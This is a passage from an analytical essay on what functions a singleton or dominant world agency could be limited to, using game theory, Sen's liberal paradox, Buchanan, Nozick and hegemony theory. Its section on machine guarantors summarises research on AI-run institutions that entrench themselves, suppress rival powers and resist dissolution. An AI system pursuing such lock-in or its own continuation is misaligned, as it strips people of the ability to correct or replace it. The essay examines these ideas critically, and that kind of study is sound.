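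His claim is strongest for the alliance he describes, because its eudaemonic members joined in return for a guarantee of their security. If the constitution includes that guarantee, letting those members die out would violate it, so defending the constitution requires the taxes. But the taxes then follow from what the members wrote into their agreement. An alliance made up entirely of tireless workers could just as readily defend its own constitution by taxing poets. As with the clause about threatening technologies in Goertzel's AI Nanny, a duty of self-defence covers whatever its drafters choose to protect.

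Founders can't avoid this by telling the agency to defend its machinery and ignore its constitution. Under that instruction, an agency that kept its computers and officials but removed every limit on its power would count as having survived. Founders could instead confine self-defence to the machinery and the rules about who makes decisions and how, and put any duty to protect eudaemonic life in a separate clause. An inhabitant facing a tax on outsourcing could then dispute whether the tax protects anything valuable, and the singleton couldn't answer that its survival was at stake.

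## Is "solving global coordination failures" a job with limits?

Even if the founders forbid a singleton to tax outsourcing on grounds of self-defence, it could still try to justify the tax under its coordination function. Bostrom counts the harmful evolution that the tax is meant to prevent as a global coordination problem. The coordination function might therefore restore powers that the founders had excluded from the singleton's other functions. The more problems count as coordination failures, the more powers it could restore.

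### Prisoners and radio stations

The best-known coordination failure is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor puts two bank robbers in separate cells and offers them the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

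An arms race between two countries can have the same structure. The payoffs below come from *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter from UEN Pressbooks, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A arms | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B disarms, A gets 6 by arming and 4 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming. A therefore arms in either case, B does the same, and they get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by disarming.

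Moving from 2 each to 4 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. An efficient outcome can be unfair. The outcome in which A arms and gets 6 while B gets 1 is also efficient, because any change that helps B makes A worse off.

A pure coordination game is a much easier problem. Suppose two radio stations near a border can each broadcast on either of two equally good frequencies. They get 4 each if they choose different frequencies, and nothing if they choose the same one and drown each other out. They only need a convention about who uses which, and neither gains by breaking it. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) drew this contrast for relations between states, saying that coordination enforces itself, while cases like the prisoner's dilemma require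 what he calls collaboration, with ways to detect cheating and make the parties comply.

Stein uses "coordination" more narrowly than is common in writing about AI and the future. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls the game "an archetypal example of a coordination problem". Bostrom's examples also go well beyond Stein's sense of the word. The difference matters because a singleton could settle the radio stations' problem by publishing a list of frequencies, but it would need inspectors and penalties to end the arms race.

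### Bostrom's four problems

Bostrom gives four examples of global coordination problems that a good singleton could solve:

- Arms races: countries build weapons that could cause enormous destruction or extinction, and the race is costly even if no war follows.
- A race to colonise space: competing colonists burn up resources that all of them could have used.
- Extreme inequality: a state, a small group or one person gains a decisive technological lead, and uses it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the resources.
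- Harmful evolution: competition favours ways of life that lead to a radically dystopian world.

The race to colonise space is as clear a prisoner's dilemma as the arms race. Suppose two fleets are heading for a star system worth 100. Each can travel slowly, or burn resources worth 40 to travel fast. If both go slowly, they share the system and get 50 each. If only one goes fast, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. If both go fast, they arrive together and get 10 each. Each fleet does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and waste 80 of the 100. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which colonists behave like this unless there is a singleton.

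Extreme inequality is harder to fit to the definition. A state that has already taken most of the world's resources likes the result, so there is no alternative that everyone prefers. The case looks more like a coordination failure before any state has the lead. If ten risk-averse states each have an equal chance of winning a prize of 100, they should all prefer a guaranteed 10. Bostrom seems to be thinking of this when he says that a singleton created beforehand could have led to a more equitable distribution. But if one of the ten has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse an equal share and may hold out for half the prize or more. A deal that all ten prefer to the race could still be very unequal. A singleton that insisted on equal shares would be acting on a view about justice that may be good but that the favourite doesn't share.

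Whether evolution is harmful also depends on a value judgement. If conscious, playful people give way to tireless workers, the outcome is dystopian to anybody who values play, but the workers may be content with it. A coordination failure is a result that all the agents like less than some other result, but here the result determines who the agents are. The people alive at the start might all vote to prevent a change that the people alive at the end would all vote to keep, so somebody has to decide whose votes count.

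Bostrom's list isn't complete either, since he introduces it with the word "include".

### Inefficiency everywhere

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an ordinary trade to illustrate how common the prisoner's dilemma is. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each values their own cap at 2 and the other's at 4. If they swap, they get 4 each. If Bill keeps his cap while Rose hands hers over, he gets 6 and she gets nothing. If nobody enforces the exchange, each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each. Any trade in which someone could take the goods and not pay has this structure, so a singleton with a mandate to solve coordination failures could take over contract law.

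Other cases involve no trade. An employee who stays an hour late to impress the boss makes the others look lazy, so they stay too, and soon everybody works longer with no better chance of promotion. Countries can put the same pressure on one another, since one that shortens its working week may lose business to those that don't. The word "global" in the mandate rules out less than one might expect, because almost everything people do affects somebody else, and enough small effects can add up to a worldwide problem.

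The cost of intervening sets some limit on the job. Bostrom notes that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which could cost more than coordination would gain. For example, it isn't worth sending inspectors into every office to make people go home at five. But he adds that the cost depends on the singleton's technology. If surveillance became cheap, the inspectors would be unnecessary, and the singleton's job would grow without any change to its mandate.

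A strict reading of "Pareto improvement" would limit the job much more. Disarmament is a Pareto improvement for the two governments in the table, but not once the workers in the missile factory are counted. Stein makes a similar point about the original story, in which everyone except the two robbers is glad that they confess. Firms that want to fix prices are in the same position as the robbers, and their customers benefit when the cartel collapses. A singleton that solved every group's coordination failures would help cartels, so it should count everybody's interests. But with billions of people to count, nearly every change makes someone worse off, and a singleton that waited for a change that harmed nobody might never act.

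Founders might loosen the unanimity rule so that the singleton could act when 99 per cent of people prefer a change, but this can lead to a cycle of changes. Suppose that a hundred regions rank a hundred possible rules. Region 1 ranks them in order from rule 1 to rule 100. Region 2 starts with rule 2 and puts rule 1 last, region 3 starts with rule 3 and ends with rules 1 and 2, and so on. Ninety-nine regions prefer rule 1 to rule 2, because only region 2 disagrees. Likewise, 99 prefer rule 2 to rule 3, and so on up to rule 100, which 99 prefer to rule 1. Starting from any rule, the singleton could make a hundred changes, each with 99 per cent support, and end up back at that rule. Whoever decided when to stop would in effect choose the rule. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) credits Temkin with showing in 1987 that an extension of the unanimity rule could produce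 a cycle, and finds that even a very limited extension can do so.

The other way to loosen the rule is to let large gains for some people outweigh small losses for others. That avoids the circle, but the singleton then has to compare everybody's gains and losses, and it could use those comparisons to justify almost any policy.

### The prude and the lewd reader

Even a strict Pareto rule can interfere with choices that most people would call private. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He imagines two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

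Prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he relishes the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
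- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Suppose that each man's own reading is his own business. Prude's preference should then decide between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, so it is better that nobody reads it. Lewd's preference should decide between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, so it is better that Lewd reads it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. The social ranking is therefore circular: nobody reading beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading. Econlib, an economics website, concludes that the paradox "ties the liberal society in knots".

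Sen's theorem shows that no rule for ranking social outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. The theorem doesn't determine which requirement to give up, but a mandate to solve all coordination failures would give up the final say over private matters, because it puts unanimous preferences first. In Sen's example, Lewd reads a novel and Prude doesn't if each is left alone, but both would rather Prude read it instead of Lewd. This is a coordination failure by the usual definition, so a singleton bound to fix it would have to make Prude read the novel and keep Lewd from reading it.

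The same thing could happen on a larger scale. Suppose two countries with different religions each hold an annual festival. Each gains 1 from its own festival and loses 2 from being offended by the other's. If both hold their festivals, each gets −1. If both abolish them, each gets 0. If only one abolishes its festival, it gets −2 and the other gets 1. These payoffs have the same order as the robbers', so neither country will give up its festival unilaterally, and both countries would be better off, by their own standards, if the singleton banned both festivals. Mutual intolerance is therefore enough to give the singleton a reason to suppress two religions.

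Using a different idea of liberty doesn't seem to avoid Sen's paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends republican freedom, the view that people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that this idea is formally very similar to Sen's condition and runs into a version of the same paradox.

### Who gains from the solution?

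The games so far have had one obvious solution. Real problems usually have several, and the parties disagree about which is best. Suppose the two countries in the arms race could sign any of three disarmament treaties, with payoffs of 4 and 4, 6 and 3, or 3 and 6. Both countries do better under any of these treaties than in the race, which gives them 2 each. But switching from one treaty to another always makes one country worse off, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank them.

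In *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991) studied how states had agreed, or failed to agree, about radio broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and observing other countries from space. He argued that the main obstacle was disagreement about which efficient outcome to choose, rather than market failure. The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient outcomes. In broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no international rules developed and the stronger states did as they pleased. Allocating the spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, because everyone mainly wanted to avoid interference. Once new technology gave more states an interest in particular frequencies, they fought over the shares, and their relative bargaining power mostly determined the outcome.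 Krasner complained that economists' talk of market failure made cooperation look like a puzzle for clever people to solve and hid the role of power.

On this view, an agency that solves a coordination failure also decides who gets what. A mandate that mentions only solving failures lets the agency make that second decision without guidance. It could give its friends twice as much as its critics every time and still truthfully claim that everyone was better off.

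Fearon (1998) qualifies Krasner's account in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, arguing that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves problems of both distribution and cheating, rather than only one. States first have to bargain over the terms and then enforce them. This strengthens the case against an unlimited coordination function, since even an arms treaty, the standard example of an enforcement problem, begins with an argument about shares.

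Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, reply that power need not affect the policy if states can pay each other. In their model, a challenger makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which a defender can reject. Suppose the defender is a neighbour, and the challenger offers it the right to catch x million tonnes of fish in a shared sea. The catch is worth 12x − x² to the neighbour and costs the challenger x². Without payments, the challenger offers just enough fish to match what the neighbour would get by walking away. That is 1 million tonnes if the neighbour is weak and walking away is worth 11, and 2 million if it is strong and walking away is worth 20. With payments, they agree on 3 million tonnes in both cases, because at that point the neighbour's gain from one more tonne equals the challenger's cost. The catch is then worth 27 to the neighbour, which pays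 the challenger 16 if it is weak and 7 if it is strong.

The paper's real-world example is a dispute over American cotton subsidies. The World Trade Organization ruled against the subsidies in 2008, but the United States kept them and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

Payments would let a singleton choose the efficient policy and deal with distribution separately, which makes favouritism easier to see. But somebody would still have to set the amount, and it would not be negotiated, because nobody under a singleton can walk away. The model also assumes that states can pay whatever the bargain requires, which a poor country might be unable to do. And the cotton deal between two governments did nothing in itself for growers elsewhere.

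### Four ways to limit the job

Founders could set a threshold for how high the stakes must be, list the problems the singleton may address, let it act only on request, or make it ignore people's preferences about how others live their private lives. The table applies each of these limits on the coordination function separately. Its threshold is the one Bostrom sets for devastation in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", and its listed problems are the four he names.

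| May the singleton act? | Threshold of stakes | Named problems | Only on request | Ignoring preferences about others' private lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to build doomsday weapons | Yes | Yes | If both sides ask | Yes |
| Wasteful race to colonise space | No | Yes | If all the racers ask | Yes |
| One state uses its lead to take most resources | Only if the result is devastating | Yes | Not if the leader must ask too | Yes |
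| Tireless workers replace playful people | Unclear | Yes | Only if the future workers needn't ask | Only to protect other people's resources |
| Ever longer working hours | No | No | If the countries ask | Yes |
| Two festivals that offend each other's neighbours | No | No | If both countries ask | No |

A threshold excludes small inefficiencies, but it relies on forecasts that the singleton would make itself. The singleton could also group many small failures together until they passed the threshold, or treat a trade dispute as the first step towards a world war. A threshold also doesn't help with distribution, and there is more to distribute when the stakes are higher.

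Naming the problems gives citizens something definite to check. "Arms race" is fairly clear, particularly if the founders add a count of warheads. "Extreme inequality" and "undesirable evolution" are vague enough that a singleton with strong views could fit most of social policy into them. Any list will also be incomplete. Nobody drafting one in 1900 would have thought of antibiotic resistance or nuclear weapons, so the founders would have to either accept that the singleton can't deal with new problems or let somebody add to the list. If the singleton itself can add to it, the list doesn't limit what it can do.

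A singleton that acts only on request stays out of a dispute until the parties want it there, but it still has discretion over who may ask and on whose behalf. If every party must ask, any party that profits from the failure can block the solution. If a request from nearly all of them is enough, the hundred regions could ask it to change the rules permanently.

Ignoring preferences about other people's private lives addresses the most alarming cases raised by Sen's theorem. If neither Prude's wishes about Lewd's reading nor Lewd's wishes about Prude's count, the singleton has nothing to fix. It would leave the festivals alone for the same reason. This limit also changes Bostrom's problem of the joyless workers. Someone who dislikes the thought of them has a preference about how other people live, so only the workers' effect on the resources left for everybody else would count.

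The difficulty is deciding what is private. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper on comparing preferences, notes that Sen's idea of liberty makes sense for personal matters such as the colour of one's wallpaper. Applied to state surveillance, Sen's idea would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of the system. Wallpaper and surveillance are easy cases, but copying oneself, educating one's children and eating meat are not. A singleton could also narrow the private sphere whenever it wanted to act. But the limit wouldn't protect the rulers of Yudkowsky's hell polis, because the victims there object to what is done to their own lives.

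This limit need not stop people from making private bargains. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) gives a formal version of John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty and shows that it permits every Pareto improvement and some other changes. Permitting a change is different from requiring it. Prude may agree to read the novel if Lewd agrees not to, but nobody else has the right to impose the arrangement just because both would like it.

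### The best case for a bounded version

Defenders of a limited coordination function can point out that people solve many coordination problems without a singleton. Conventions about frequencies are self-enforcing. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, parties that expect to meet again can cooperate by threatening to retaliate, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. In Fearon's example, each side leaves the other's spy satellites alone because it doesn't want to lose its own. The office workers and the cap traders can also use contracts, unions and courts.

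Stein, writing during the Cold War, explains why the threat of retaliation often fails to sustain cooperation between states. It works only if the game continues indefinitely, and a state that might disappear can't rely on that. When the stakes are high enough, the fear of being exploited once outweighs the benefits of future cooperation. This suggests a boundary based on the nature of the problem rather than a number the founders picked. The singleton would step in only where one defeat could leave the loser no later chance to retaliate or renegotiate. Arms races in decisive weapons meet this condition, and so does the race to colonise space, if whoever arrives first can keep what they find. The festivals don't meet it, and neither do long working hours, because a country that regrets them can shorten them next year.

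Founders would probably want to extend the condition to harms like severe global warming, which would build up over many rounds, none of them final, and could become irreversible before the parties learned to cooperate. They would then need somebody to judge when a slow harm was about to become irreversible. The job would still be much smaller than solving every coordination failure that people might agree to end. It would also remain distinct from threat-blocking, since the colonists' race could waste most of a galaxy without killing anyone.

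To answer Krasner, the founders could fix the shares in advance. The economist Ronald Coase made a similar proposal for American radio in 1959, when the government held hearings to decide which applicants would serve the public interest. According to Essential Scholars (2023), Coase thought the aim should be to get the most value out of the spectrum, with interference as one constraint to manage, and asked why the government shouldn't define property rights in the spectrum instead of holding hearings. A singleton could do the same with unclaimed star systems. Each inhabitant would receive an equal, tradable share, and the singleton would keep the register and stop ships that weren't backed by shares. It would not decide who settled where, and trade would move the shares to whoever valued them most.

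Krasner's problem would then arise at the founding, when everyone would want a rule that favoured them. Fearon's model suggests that this bargaining could be slow. Cooperation theorists had argued that states cooperate more readily the more they care about the future. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes agreements easier to enforce, but it also makes states hold out longer for better terms, since they will have to live with those terms for longer. Few agreements would last as long as a singleton's founding rules. If the bargainers gave up and left a gap, the singleton would have to fill it. For instance, equal shares for every inhabitant would require a rule for people who copy themselves. Without one, the singleton would have to decide how much of the galaxy a million copies of the same person should get.

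## Could a singleton only enforce agreements that others make?

If the inhabitants of the galaxy negotiated their shares of it, the singleton could enforce the result without having to choose anyone's share. On this proposal, states, firms and people make whatever agreements they like, and the singleton checks that the parties keep them and penalises those who don't. An agency of this kind, a guarantor, would set no policy and would not need a list of coordination failures or an opinion about the best solution to any of them.

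### Covenants and the sword

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Without a common power to punish cheats, people who keep their promises can't count on others to do the same, so everyone relies on their own strength, and kingdoms weaken their neighbours for fear of invasion. Hobbes thought ants and bees manage without a ruler because what is good for each of them is good for all, but that human agreement is artificial and needs a power to make it last.

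But Hobbes's ruler does much more than enforce promises. Everyone authorises one man or assembly to use the strength of all "as he shall think expedient" for peace and defence. Hobbes believed that if people each kept the right to judge how to use their joint strength, they would disagree and cancel out one another's efforts. That is a good reason to have a single judge of whether promises have been broken, but a weaker reason to let that judge decide what everybody should promise.

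### Buchanan's two states

The economist James Buchanan separated these jobs in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He starts with two people on an island without law. Each spends part of his effort producing goods, part guarding them and part stealing the other's. Both gain if they agree to guard and steal less, and Buchanan treats this disarmament pact as the beginning of law. The payoffs he gives for keeping or breaking it form a prisoner's dilemma.

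| | B respects A's rights | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A respects B's rights | 19, 7 | 3, 11 |
| A doesn't | 22, 1 | 9, 2 |

Between two people, the threat of retaliation may be enough to uphold an agreement not to steal. In a community of a hundred, one person's theft hardly affects how the rest behave, and those who weren't robbed have no direct interest in punishing the thief. So the community hires an outsider to punish thieves.

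Suppose the outsider takes 7 from anyone who cheats. If B respects A's rights, A gets 19 by respecting B's and 15, down from 22, by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 3 by respecting B's rights and 2, down from 9, by cheating. A therefore does better by respecting B's rights whatever B does, and the same is true of B. A also has reason to sign the pact, provided that it binds nobody until both have signed. If B signs, A gets 19 by signing and 9 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 9 either way. If the pact instead bound A as soon as A signed, A might have to keep it while B was free to ignore it, and get only 3.

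Buchanan compares the enforcer to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The boys divide the marbles and choose the game, and the referee only enforces the rules. Buchanan calls government in this role the protective state. In his view it makes no choices, because whether someone has broken a contract is a matter of fact. The productive state supplies public goods, which everyone can enjoy together. His example, from Hume, is draining a village meadow. Each villager would rather leave the cost to the others, so they have to decide together how much drainage to buy and who pays. Such choices belong to a legislature. The Fraser Institute (2023), in a guide to Buchanan's work, says the productive state best embodies his idea of politics as a form of exchange.

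By the tests used earlier, these are two separate functions. The referee deals with a stolen marble, and the drainage fund deals with a flooded meadow. The two can also conflict, since a poor village may have to choose between a constable and a drain, and neither aim determines which it should pick.

Buchanan's claim that the protective state makes no choices is harder to accept. He classes enforcement as a public good, and adds that people wouldn't order an enforcer to protect their rights regardless of cost, because they would be paying. Somebody therefore has to choose how many constables to hire and how harshly to punish. By his own definitions, those choices belong to the productive state. In his Econlib summary of the book, he writes that the state's double role "generates its own confusions and misunderstandings". The Mercatus Center's *The Protective State* also counts territorial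 defence as part of the protective state, and nobody can work out the right size of an army from a contract.

An enforcer therefore has its own function but needs decisions from others to perform it. A guarantor could get those decisions from the parties if each treaty specified the inspections, the penalties and who would pay for them.

### Nozick's dominant agency

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) derives a similar agency without assuming that anyone agreed to create it. People who have rights but no government hire protection agencies. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies either fight or accept a common arbitrator, and in the end one agency, or one federation of them, dominates each territory. A few independents insist on enforcing their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to use methods on its clients that it considers unreliable, since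 a client might suffer for something he didn't do. This puts the independents at a disadvantage, so the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The agency is then what Nozick calls a minimal state, which protects everybody in its territory against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing more.

The agency becomes a state when it rules on the independents, who signed nothing, so no contract with them fixes how reliable a method has to be. Nozick would say that the agency is applying rights that people already have, but its clients and the independents disagree about how much risk those rights allow, and the agency wins because it is stronger. The economist Murray Rothbard drew the line earlier. According to Mises Wire's *Buchanan and Anarchism*, he held that people may hire whatever protection they like, but that no monopoly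 state can justly take over the service and tax them for it.

### Machines as guarantors

Buchanan saw that a real referee would have to come from among the players. He wished for a God who would punish breaches of human rules without exploiting the power, and he considered robots, such as a television set that explodes when a thief carries it off. He doubted that people would accept such devices, but they would solve the problem that human enforcers find punishing people unpleasant. In one example, a citizen values an obedient neighbour at 4, an unpunished crime at −1 and a punished one at −2. Once the crime has happened, he would rather let it go. But if a firm commitment to punish prevents two crimes in three, it is worth 2 to him on average, compared with −1 for leniency. Buchanan therefore wanted people to choose the penalties in advance and give an outside agent instructions that they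 couldn't revoke.

Advanced AI might provide such an agent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how a singleton could form in a world that already had many superintelligent systems. A second technological leap might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, or the powers might unite by treaty. Bostrom sees the same two obstacles to such a treaty as Fearon did, cheating and disagreement over how to divide the gains, and a trusted enforcer removes only the cheating.

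In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how rivals might build a singleton to enforce an agreement between them. The rivals would jointly design AI systems that embodied a compromise between their values, then arm those systems to enforce it. More broadly, the paper claims that an institution run by such systems could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself. They are more confident that the institution could store its instructions and defeat its enemies than that the systems' goals would never drift. They also assume that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

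AI systems might also bind themselves without a separate enforcer. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AIs might fail to cooperate. An AI that can make credible commitments could promise to cooperate if and only if the other side has committed to the same strategy. The island pact has the same condition, but it relies on an outsider instead of the parties' own machinery. The ability to commit could also make conflict worse, because two AIs might each lock in a demand that the other can't accept. DiGiovanni wants parties to change how they bargain so that a breakdown does everyone less harm, whatever their original strategies. Two states might agree, for instance, to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail, which would spare them a real war but wouldn't make either side's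 demands more reasonable.

Other proposals concern checking compliance. Steve Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that AI will make mathematically provable contracts possible, and that these could constrain AI systems better than legal liability does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement on superintelligent AI would rely on inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers, which risks leaking sensitive information. A machine inspector that all sides trusted could examine everything and report only whether a state had complied.

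### Ten states and one holdout

Suppose ten states are negotiating a ban on a new weapon. A state that builds it gains 4 and imposes a loss of 1 on each of the other nine. If all ten build it, each ends up with 4 − 9 = −5. If none does, each gets 0. But whatever the others do, a state gains 4 by building, so without enforcement all ten build. Now add a guarantor that will destroy any weapon a signatory makes, and a treaty that takes effect only when all ten have signed. Each state then gets 0 if all ten sign and −5 if any refuses, so all of them should sign.

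The tenth state then announces that it will sign only if each of the others pays it 4. The nine would end up with −4 each, which is still better than −5, and the holdout would get 36. The guarantor can enforce this treaty as easily as the one without payments. The nine might pay, or they might refuse to discourage imitators. If two states demand 30 each, the other eight will certainly refuse, because the treaty is worth only 40 to them in total. All ten then build the weapon, even though the guarantor could have enforced a treaty perfectly.

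The nine could also go ahead alone. They would get −1 each and the holdout would get 4, so it would have no reason to join, and each of the nine would also do better by leaving. How far the treaty shrinks depends on how many signatures it needs. If it needs six, it shrinks to six members, because anyone who left then would end the treaty and get −5. The six members get −4 each, and the four states outside get 1 each. Requiring ten signatures gives the best result, but it also gives every state a veto. Enforcement is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of signatures required.

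Buchanan's answer to holdouts is to exclude them. If the villagers can keep a man off the drained meadow until he pays, he will pay. Nobody can exclude a state from the safety of a world without the weapon, so Buchanan would have to make participation part of membership. In his model nobody has the right to withdraw from the community, but every decision needs unanimous consent. He recognises that unanimity may be too slow, and reports that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell would have settled for about five-sixths. Among ten states, that means nine could bind a lone holdout against its will. The holdout would have to accept this rule in advance, and it may have good reasons not to. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how an American plan for world order after the Second World War collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could easily outvote his own.

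A guarantor doesn't have to make policy when some parties hold out, because it can let the talks fail. If the founders want it to stop the weapon whether or not the ten agree, they want a threat-blocker instead.

### Outsiders and threats

Suppose the nine states sign a second agreement not to trade with the holdout until it joins the ban. If the holdout would lose more than 4 from the embargo, it will sign. A guarantor that enforces the embargo is still only holding the nine to their promises, but the embargo is meant to hurt a state that made no promise. Two countries could also harm a third by agreeing to dump their waste in a river that flows into it.

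A defender of the pure guarantor can reply that it should refuse to enforce any agreement that violates an outsider's rights. In Buchanan's scheme it would know those rights, because everyone agreed on them before any other bargaining began. This reply works as long as that first agreement covers every kind of harm. But Buchanan himself observes that nobody may have had reason to want general laws against air pollution until the internal combustion engine arrived. When another technology pollutes in a new way, either everyone must agree on new rights, which lets anyone hold out again, or the guarantor must decide whether the pollution counts as harm, which is making policy. Nozick suggests compensating the outsider, but somebody would still have to set the amount.

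Threats raise the same difficulty between the parties themselves. Hobbes thought that a man who acts out of fear still acts freely, and in his chapter on contracts he says that someone who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it. Buchanan's parties also start from whatever each can hold by force. The strong, whom Econlib calls "Rambos", may have to be "bought off" by the weak before they will sign. At the extreme, Buchanan allows a pact in which the weak work for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence. Such bargains have usually broken down when the balance of power shifted, but a guarantor built to last for millions of years would go on enforcing them.

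The guarantor could refuse to enforce promises made under threat. But the ten states are negotiating because they fear one another's weapons, so the rule would have to distinguish acceptable fear from unacceptable fear. The usual test is whether the person making the threat had a right to carry it out. That depends on the same list of rights, and when the list doesn't settle a case, the guarantor has to decide it. In Hobbes's example, a victim who promises a thief a ransom owes it until the civil law releases him, and in Hobbes's system the sovereign makes the civil law.

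### Gaps in the agreement

The ten states' treaty bans a weapon with a warhead, but twenty years later one of them builds something equally destructive without one. The referee at the marbles game could ask the boys what they meant by a rule. Asking the states wouldn't settle the dispute, because the one with the new weapon will say it meant to ban only weapons with warheads.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a method for cases like this. Their institution would start up fresh copies of its original AI systems, which have not drifted, and explain the new situation to them. It would brief several copies in different ways and let them argue, so that the ruling doesn't depend on a single briefing. It could also take a majority vote of systems with slightly different backgrounds. These steps make the ruling faithful to the judgement that the founders built in. But if the founders never thought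 about weapons without warheads, the copies are judging for themselves, however consistently. Omohundro's provable contracts would have the same limit, because proving that a system obeys a text doesn't prove that the text covers the case.

Founders who want the guarantor to exercise no judgement could adopt the default that whatever a treaty doesn't ban is legal until the parties amend it. This keeps the guarantor out of policy but harms the ten states, because the one with the new weapon can veto any amendment and the others will soon copy the weapon. The opposite default, which bans everything that might be a weapon until the parties permit it, would let any one state block a new kind of rocket or reactor. Either default keeps the guarantor's job mechanical only if the founders choose it knowing that it will sometimes be disastrous.

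### Agreements against the guarantor

People might want a singleton to enforce an agreement to get rid of it. Hobbes rules out such agreements, since he holds that subjects who have made one sovereign can't lawfully covenant among themselves to obey another without his permission. A guarantor whose only job is to make agreements binding has less reason to object. If every party to every treaty wants to dissolve the guarantor, it has nobody left to protect, and refusing would show that it had acquired an aim of its own. But if nine of ten states want it gone and the tenth relies on it, defending itself is still a way of keeping its promise to the tenth.

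Agreements that only might weaken the guarantor are harder cases. Finnveden and colleagues list what a dominant institution would probably have to prevent in order to last: weapons of mass destruction, any institution approaching its own economic or military strength, and colonists leaving its domain for uninhabited parts of space. Suppose a shipbuilding cooperative breaks no contract and all its members consent to it. If it grew large enough to protect treaty-breakers, the guarantor would have to forbid it or at least limit its size. No agreement would set that limit, because the cooperative's members would never have accepted one. This is rival prevention, and it requires rules about shipyards, which are policy.

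Finnveden's institution needs only a large majority of the world's powers behind it, so some people would live under a guarantor they had refused to join. This weakens the reply that everyone accepted such rules on joining the founding treaty.

### Who may sign?

A guarantor has to know whose signature counts before it can enforce anything, and the parties can't settle this by agreement, because until it is settled nobody knows who the parties are. Suppose that a general seizes power in one of the ten states and signs a treaty giving away its coast, and the elected government in exile says the treaty is void. The guarantor has to recognise one of them, and either choice is a policy decision. If a province breaks away and declares that it never promised anything, the guarantor must decide whether the weapons ban still binds it.

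People born later never signed either. Buchanan's basic model avoids the problem by assuming that the same people make the contract and live under it. Later in the book he compares inherited law to an inherited building that earns its owner 10 a year. The heir dislikes the architecture and could earn more elsewhere, but he can't sell the building as it stands and scrapping it would bring in only 20, so he does better to keep it. The grandchildren of the ten states' negotiators might reason the same way about the weapons ban, since ending it could start the race again. That is a good reason to keep the treaty if they can choose, but a guarantor with irrevocable instructions wouldn't give them that choice. The founders could make every treaty lapse after thirty years unless the living renew it. That would give each generation a say, but it would also let a new holdout demand concessions every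 thirty years.

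## What do theories of hegemony say a dominant power must supply?

Britain for much of the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 were each strong enough to uphold rules for many other states without governing them. Scholars of international relations call such a state a hegemon, and they have argued since the 1970s about what it must do to keep order. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) defines the theory of hegemonic stability as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

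A hegemon falls well short of a singleton because other states can refuse its demands. Britain, for example, never persuaded or forced the United States to give up its high tariffs. But hegemony theory is the most developed attempt to list the jobs of one dominant power, and scholars can check that list against history because hegemons, unlike the Sysop or the AI Nanny, have existed.

### Kindleberger's list

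The economist Charles Kindleberger, who had helped to design the Marshall Plan, gave the original list in *The World in Depression* (1973). He wanted to explain why the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and lasted so long. In a passage reprinted by Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he says that Britain couldn't stabilise the world economy and the United States wouldn't. He names three ways in which one of them should have done it:

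- Keeping "a relatively open market for distress goods", which are goods that producers have to sell at almost any price.
- "Counter-cyclical long-term lending", which means lending more abroad when business is bad.
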